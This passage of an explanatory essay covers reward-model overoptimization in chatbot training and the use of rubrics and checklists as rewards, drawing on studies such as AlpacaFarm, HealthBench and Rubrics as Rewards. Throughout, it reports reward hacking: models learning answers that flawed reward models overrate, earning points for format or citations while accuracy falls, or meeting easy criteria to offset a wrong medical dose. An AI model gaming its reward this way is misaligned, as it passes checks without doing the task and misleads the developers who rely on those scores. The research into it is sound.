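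Errors unrelated to quality can only pull the result back toward average. The result can be worse than a random answer only if the proxy overrates bad answers in particular. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a chatbot gives one of three answers. Two are common, with probabilities of 49% each and qualities of .9 and .6. The third has a probability of 2% and a quality of .4. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly but scores the third highest because of an irrelevant feature.

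This proxy correctly ranks 92% of random pairs of different answers. A single random answer has an average quality of .74, and picking the one with the highest proxy score out of 4 raises this to .84. The average falls to .76 with 16 candidates and .47 with 100, because larger sets are more likely to include the third answer, and a set of 100 nearly always does. Raters who compared random pairs would have seen that answer in only about 4% of them.

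Gao and colleagues think that unfamiliar answers like this explain most of the decline they found. Their example is a proxy that has learned to score longer answers higher. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the training data, and at those lengths adding more no longer helps. Perelman's 999-word essays were similarly unfamiliar, since few students would write nonsense at such length.

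### Rater noise under optimization

Fitting a reward model to a limited number of labels does not cancel all of their noise. The remaining noise becomes a fixed error in the model that a chatbot can learn to exploit.

*AlpacaFarm* reports evidence that noise in the raters' choices matters. It trained chatbots with choices from people, from GPT-4, and from 13 simulated raters, with 25% of the simulated raters' choices flipped at random. The chatbots' quality showed the familiar rise and fall with the human and simulated raters, but not with GPT-4. GPT-4 was also more consistent. A single choice differed from the majority of three others 10% of the time for GPT-4, 35% for people and 43% for the simulated raters.

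Each kind of rater judged chatbots trained on its own choices, so the comparison isn't quite fair. GPT-4 might have missed a decline because its ratings favored the traits its earlier choices had reinforced. The researchers also had people compare the best chatbots with an older OpenAI model, which avoids this problem.

| Source of the training choices | Wins against the older model, judged by people |
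|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated raters, 25% of choices flipped | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Training on the noisy simulation did not improve results, while training on GPT-4's consistent choices improved them by about six points. Training on human choices worked best, even though they were much noisier than GPT-4's. The judges were also human, so human choices may have carried more information about what the judges wanted, including any mistakes the judges shared with the raters.

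In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao's design with openly available models and flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to match the rate at which human raters commonly disagree. Random flips are milder than human error because they favour no particular kind of answer.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much it helps to train a proxy on more comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion weights and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then varied the number of answers it chose from, up to 8,192, to find the number at which its top-scored answer got the highest gold score. The peak gold score rose roughly in line with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons.

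On that curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from the first 10,000 or so. The same curve also fitted, though less closely, when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted about as well as the square root of log *M*, so the exact formula is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly under either one.

Aouad and colleagues explain the curve by likening optimization to using noisy comparisons to pick the largest of many normally distributed numbers. The expected maximum of *n* such numbers grows roughly as √(2 log *n*), and labels can help identify a good answer only among the answers they cover. The gold scores for the four requests they examined were not quite normal, with more very low scores than a normal distribution would have, but the curve still fit.

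### Rises, falls and exceptions

The same pattern appears in methods that skip the usual reward model and adjust a chatbot directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning described these methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

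In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model learned to answer medical questions from scores on a checklist. Its true score on questions outside the training set peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps. By step 600, the true score had fallen below that peak, while the proxy score had risen to 72%. On a set of science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

Developers can run into the problem even when they know the right answers. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a program that searched for information and earned separate points for searching often, citing sources and using the right format. Its reward reached about .50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward was a sum, so points for these behaviors could offset a wrong answer. Dawes's formulas also let a strong cue offset a weak one, but his applicants could not fake their grade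 averages.

Optimizing a flawed reward doesn't always lower true quality. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about charts and was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward grew by a factor of 4.7 and its accuracy by a factor of 1.1, so the training did little for accuracy but didn't reduce it on average.

Researchers disagree about how general the decline is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a rise followed by a fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that choose among finished answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four possible shapes that Khalaf and colleagues described in 2025: steady improvement, a rise and fall, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. It shows that the fall is not inevitable, since a proxy that overrates every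 answer by the same amount still picks the best one. The proxy with rare huge mistakes can produce another rise after the fall, because with enough answers many are overrated and the proxy picks the best of those.

### Fresh labels, ensembles and limits on drift

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the optimized chatbot's answers and retrain the reward model on them. In the example with three answers, the bad one appears in about 4% of random pairs from the original chatbot, but in almost half of pairs once the chatbot gives the best of 16 answers by proxy score. ETS did something similar when it trained a detector on BABEL essays.

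Gao and colleagues derived how much this should help in reinforcement learning. If developers cover the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round adds (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)). The total is

*d* (α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

which is β*d* log *k* more than a single round would give. Four rounds therefore add twice as much as two. This is a prediction, not a measurement. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. Fresh labels also help only if raters recognize the bad answer as bad. If they like padding or flattery, each round will confirm the preference.

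Another option is an ensemble, a group of reward models that each score every answer. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same labels, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. They tried averaging the five scores, taking the lowest, and subtracting points when the five disagreed. In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when labels were noisy.

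With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the other two methods did not. If one model overrates an answer by 10 points, the average rises by 2, which may be enough for a bad answer to score highest, while the lowest score does not change. During reinforcement learning with noisy labels, disagreement among the five models grew to about 2.5 times its initial level under averaging, but rose only about 20% with the penalty for disagreement. The chatbot trained on averages had apparently learned to give answers that only some of the models overrated.

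The benefit of combining models depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose that five models each correlate at .6 with quality. If their errors are independent and normal, their average correlates at .86, and using it to pick the best of 16 candidates raises expected quality by 1.52 standard deviations, compared with 1.06 for a single model. If half of each model's error variance is common to all five, the correlation is only .70 and the gain 1.23. Models trained on the same human choices will all reproduce the raters' misconceptions, so disagreement between the models will not reveal them. Coste's label flips were random, so they did not test this case.

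Developers can also limit how far the chatbot drifts from its starting point, usually by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the current and starting models. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early, ending the drift sooner without improving quality at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization with a single reward model, and this lowered quality considerably. With an ensemble that used the lowest score or the penalty for disagreement, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with almost no loss of quality.

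*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a controller for drift to its training method. With the controller off, quality peaked and then kept declining, as it did with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. Correcting for a single feature seems less reliable. In the study of methods without a reward model, a correction for length changed the balance between drift and quality but did not eliminate overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

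Setting a limit requires some idea of where quality peaks. Gao, Coste and Aouad could see the peak only because they had a gold model. As a rough guide, Aouad's theory implies that the useful amount of drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so twice as many comparisons would justify choosing from at most about twice as many answers. The theory doesn't give the starting figure, so a developer would still need some trustworthy judgments of optimized answers to find it.

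## Rubrics and checklists as a return to explicit weights

A chatbot can exploit an ordinary reward model partly because nobody chose which features the model rewards. A rubric fixes them in advance. People or language models list what a good answer should contain, an LLM grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a fixed rule adds up the points:

score = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

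Each *c* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each *w* is the number of points for that criterion. Dawes recommended the same division of labour, in which people choose and code the cues, as Einhorn's doctors did with biopsies, and a formula combines them. With a rubric, however, a language model codes the answer and sometimes writes the criteria too, so the method depends on language models being good at the part that Dawes assigned to people.

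### Fourteen weights fitted to raters' choices

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) follows Goldberg's method most closely. Go and colleagues chose 13 features of an answer, such as whether it is factually correct, easy to read or detailed enough, and had a language model rate each one from 1 to 10. They added the answer's length, standardized all 14 scores, and used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted raters' choices between pairs of answers. They then used the resulting formula in place of the raters, while Sharma and colleagues used a similar one to explain raters' choices.

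In one example, a user asks what you can create with Java. One answer is a sentence about applications that run on a computer, and the other is "Robots". The first scores 2.26 standard deviations higher on factual correctness, which has a weight of .187 and so adds .42 to its lead. Detail adds .23, helpfulness .17 and attention to context .10. Readability adds nothing because both answers score the same. On these five features the first answer leads by .93, so the formula predicts that 72% of raters would choose it.

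Go and colleagues used Gao's design to test how the formula held up under optimization. They trained formulas and an ordinary reward model on a gold model's choices, used each to pick the best of up to 256 answers, and checked whether the gold score rose with the proxy score. A rank correlation of 1 means it always did. In a separate test with models trained on human choices, Claude 2 compared the best of 16 answers with a random one from the same set.

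| | Rank correlation, Anthropic's comparisons | Rank correlation, Reddit comparisons | Wins against a random answer, Anthropic | Wins against a random answer, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, GPT-3.5 rates the features | .997 | .981 | 81% | 67% |
| Formula, Flan-T5 rates the features | .926 | .928 | 74% | 58% |
| Ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5 | .665 | .057 | 59% | 56% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both methods use the same language model, which has 3 billion weights. The formula was much harder to exploit. It also chose clearly better answers on Anthropic's questions, but on Reddit's the difference was well within the margin of error. The correlations for GPT-3.5 come from an easier test with at most 16 answers to choose from.

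The formula has too few weights to fit raters' lapses. Two formulas fitted to separate sets of raters' choices gave consistent scores once each had more than about 500 comparisons. Ordinary reward models trained on so little data were far less consistent. But an ordinary reward model that other researchers had trained on much larger datasets won 83% and 62% of its comparisons, about as many as the formulas did. The formula's main advantage may therefore be that it needs few labels.

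The weights are a poor guide to what raters value. Readability had a weight of +.18 when GPT-3.5 rated the features and −.12 when Flan-T5 did, and the weight for helpfulness fell from .25 to .04. Most of the features are positively correlated, so by Dawes's flat maximum, quite different weights can produce similar rankings. The formula also keeps raters' shared preferences. Both versions reward length, even though a separate feature measures whether an answer is too long.

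### Physicians write the list

HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, takes its criteria from experts instead of from raters' choices. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic conversations. Doctors wrote a separate checklist for each conversation. According to TechRound, the checklists contain 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation, each worth up to 10 points or a penalty. GPT-4.1 checks each answer against the criteria. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

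OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' on 34 of the criteria and found that the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1 was .709. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which follows the same protocol, explains that this measure gives "met" and "not met" equal importance, however common each is. Physicians marked criteria "met" 77% of the time. A grader that always marked "met" would therefore agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only .44, and one that marked "met" at random 77% of the time would get .50.

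Matching physicians is a modest standard here, because breaking a judgment into small questions did not make the questions easy for physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 physician verdicts and found that two physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. They would have disagreed in about 35% of cases if both had said "met" at random at the usual rate.

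Differences in how strict physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, while the criterion accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as noise that depends on the case, but it also includes real differences in whether answers met the criterion, which a grader is supposed to detect. They also found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a question more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer questions might therefore help a little, although these flaws explained only about 3% of the variation.

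Adding up ten verdicts cancels some of the random error, but not a mistake the grader makes on every criterion of a certain kind. HealthBench also does not measure patient outcomes. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model, o3, outscored doctors, but GPT-4.1 was grading its own answers in that comparison, and a checklist may also favor a chatbot's long answer over a busy doctor's short one.

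### A weighted sum against one overall score

A developer with a list of criteria can add up verdicts on each one or give a grader the whole list and ask for one overall score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared the two methods as rewards for training a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used about 20,000 questions each from medicine and science. For each question, stronger models wrote a list of criteria, usually seven or eight, based on a reference answer.

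In the explicit version, GPT-4o-mini gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. A formula added 1 point for each essential criterion met, 0.7 for each important one, 0.3 for each optional one and 0.9 for each pitfall avoided, and divided the total by the maximum possible. In the implicit version, GPT-4o-mini read the answer and the whole list, including the importance labels, and rated the answer from 1 to 10.

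Gunjal and colleagues show in a chart that the overall score beat the weighted sum. The improvements they quote, up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a multiple-choice science test, are over a grader that gave an overall score without any list. The science test is more independent evidence because it has correct answers. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so training could have raised the HealthBench score by exploiting quirks in its grading.

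Both methods here are close to what Grove's team called mechanical, so this result is not a clear counterexample to Meehl's finding that formulas usually matched or beat overall impressions. A language model's rating doesn't depend on fatigue or on what it read an hour ago, and with the right settings it will give nearly the same rating every time. The formula therefore has little inconsistency to remove, and removing inconsistency was its main advantage over Goldberg's psychologists. The overall grader can also react to things in the answer that the list leaves out. In the lens model equation, this is the valid judgment in the remainder, which a formula loses.

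An overall grader can be consistent and still be wrong. The graders that Chen and colleagues tested were consistent but missed most of the edits that made scientific claims overreach. Gunjal and colleagues found that a list of criteria improved overall graders of every size, and small ones most. A model trained with a 7-billion-weight grader scored 26.7% on a set of medical questions when the grader had the list and 22.0% when it didn't. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%. Structured forms may have helped the doctors in Sanders's review in the same way.

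The weighted sum may also have lost for reasons unrelated to adding, such as the information lost when each criterion gets only a yes-or-no verdict. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the small language model Mistral-7B to rank groups of answers by how many criteria each answer met. Adding up how strongly the model favored "yes" over "no" on each criterion ranked 75% of the groups entirely correctly, compared with 31% when only the yes-or-no verdicts were counted, largely because many answers then tied.

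Another possible reason is a wrong sign, which Dawes's arithmetic showed to be the most damaging mistake. The formula in *Rubrics as Rewards* adds points when an answer meets a pitfall criterion, which makes sense only if the criterion describes avoiding the mistake. One of the paper's science examples is worded that way, saying the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, but a medical example describes the mistake itself, failing to mention a risk. If criteria like that entered the formula unchanged, an answer earned points for making the mistake. A grader that read the whole list could have interpreted them correctly. Pitfalls made up 13% of the medical criteria, though leaving them out made no difference in a later test.

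### How much the weights matter

In the same series of tests, Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from the lists. The trained model then scored 38.8% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, compared with 37.2% with the labels. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the labels helped. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Both results fit Dawes's view that choosing the cues matters much more than weighting them.

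Criteria with equal weights still have unequal influence if meeting some of them raises the grader's scores more than meeting others. Fan and colleagues therefore rescaled Mistral-7B's scores so that meeting any criterion raised the total by the same amount on average. Even though the rescaling used the true labels, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

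For example, suppose a grader scores two criteria separately and adds the scores. Meeting the first criterion raises its score by 20 points on average, meeting the second raises its score by only 2, and each score has random error with a standard deviation of 5. An answer that meets both criteria then beats one that meets only the first 58% of the time and one that meets only the second 98% of the time, for an average of 78%. If the scores are rescaled so that meeting either criterion adds 1 point on average, the error on the second becomes ten times as large as the error on the first, and the better answer wins only 61% of the time in either comparison. The original scores gave less influence to the criterion that the grader could hardly detect. Dawes's method of standardizing each cue by its total spread would have kept part of this benefit, because most of the spread in a badly measured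 cue is error.

Fan and colleagues got their best results by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers. But they defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria each answer met, so their experiment is about measuring the criteria, not whether some deserve more points than others.

Adding up points can give a high score to an answer that fails an essential criterion. In the medical example from *Rubrics as Rewards*, the user asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The list has two essential criteria (the right formula and the right dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, worth 5.3 points in all. An answer that gets everything right except the dose earns 4.3 points, or 81%, even though the instructions for writing the lists define an essential criterion as one without which the answer is invalid.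 An answer that gives only the correct formula and dose earns 38%.

An answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. Compensation did little harm in Dawes's admissions formula, because an applicant with weaker grades and better test scores may well succeed. But good explanations don't make a wrong dose safe, and a chatbot in training will learn to earn whichever points are easiest. Average scores can hide the problem. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that models with good average scores on HealthBench were unreliable in emergencies.

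A fixed rule doesn't have to be a sum. It can group criteria so that an answer earns points only if it meets all of them, or it can rank the criteria. For legal questions, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had an LLM grader label whether each answer attempted the question, kept to the documents provided, was correct and was complete. They compared answers on these criteria in that order, and the first difference decided which answer was better, so completeness could never make up for an invented source. When they rebuilt the comparisons with other graders' labels, only 1.2% reversed. The drawback of ranking is that a tiny difference on an early criterion outweighs any difference on a later one.

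### Criteria that nobody can write down

People often apply standards that they can't put into words. A checklist written from scratch may miss these standards, but a reward model fitted to raters' choices can pick them up.

*Rubrics as Rewards* has some evidence of this. When the language model o3-mini wrote the lists from the questions alone, the model trained with them scored 32.0% on HealthBench. When o3-mini was also given a good answer to each question, the score rose to 35.9%, evidently because the answers contained standards that o3-mini had otherwise left out. With lists written by physicians, the score was 34.8%, so experts had no clear advantage over o3-mini when it was given an expert's answer.

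Vague criteria also let in unstated standards, because they identify what the grader should assess but not how to judge it. One of the 14 features that Go and colleagues used was whether an answer "is helpful". With Flan-T5 as the grader, answers chosen by that rating alone won 71% of comparisons, against 74% for all 14 features, a difference within the margin of error. Many of HealthBench's criteria are also vague. Borgohain and Mariathas classified about 70% of its 34 shared criteria as requiring a value judgment rather than a check of facts or steps, and physicians disagreed slightly more about those.

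Developers can draw the criteria from comparisons instead of asking people to state them. They can show a language model a preferred answer and a rejected one, ask what distinguishes them, and keep the criteria that also predict other choices. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a method that finds features in text automatically. The method did about as well as Go's hand-written list with the same number of features, and better with more.

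Sharma and colleagues' formula also suggests that a list can capture most of what matters to raters. It used 23 features and predicted raters' choices almost as well as a large reward model did. If raters had relied heavily on something outside those features, the reward model should have done much better, unless it had failed to learn that too. But the data came from one collection of everyday requests, and standards may be harder to write down for a poem or a delicate conversation.

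Criteria drawn from comparisons describe what raters reward, including what they reward by mistake. Movva and colleagues, for example, found a penalty for sustainability, which nobody would have put on a checklist for a good answer. Written criteria at least let a developer see such a preference and, once the weights are fitted, set its weight to zero. In Go's formula, a developer could do this for length by changing one number, although the language model that rates "enough detail" might still favor longer answers.
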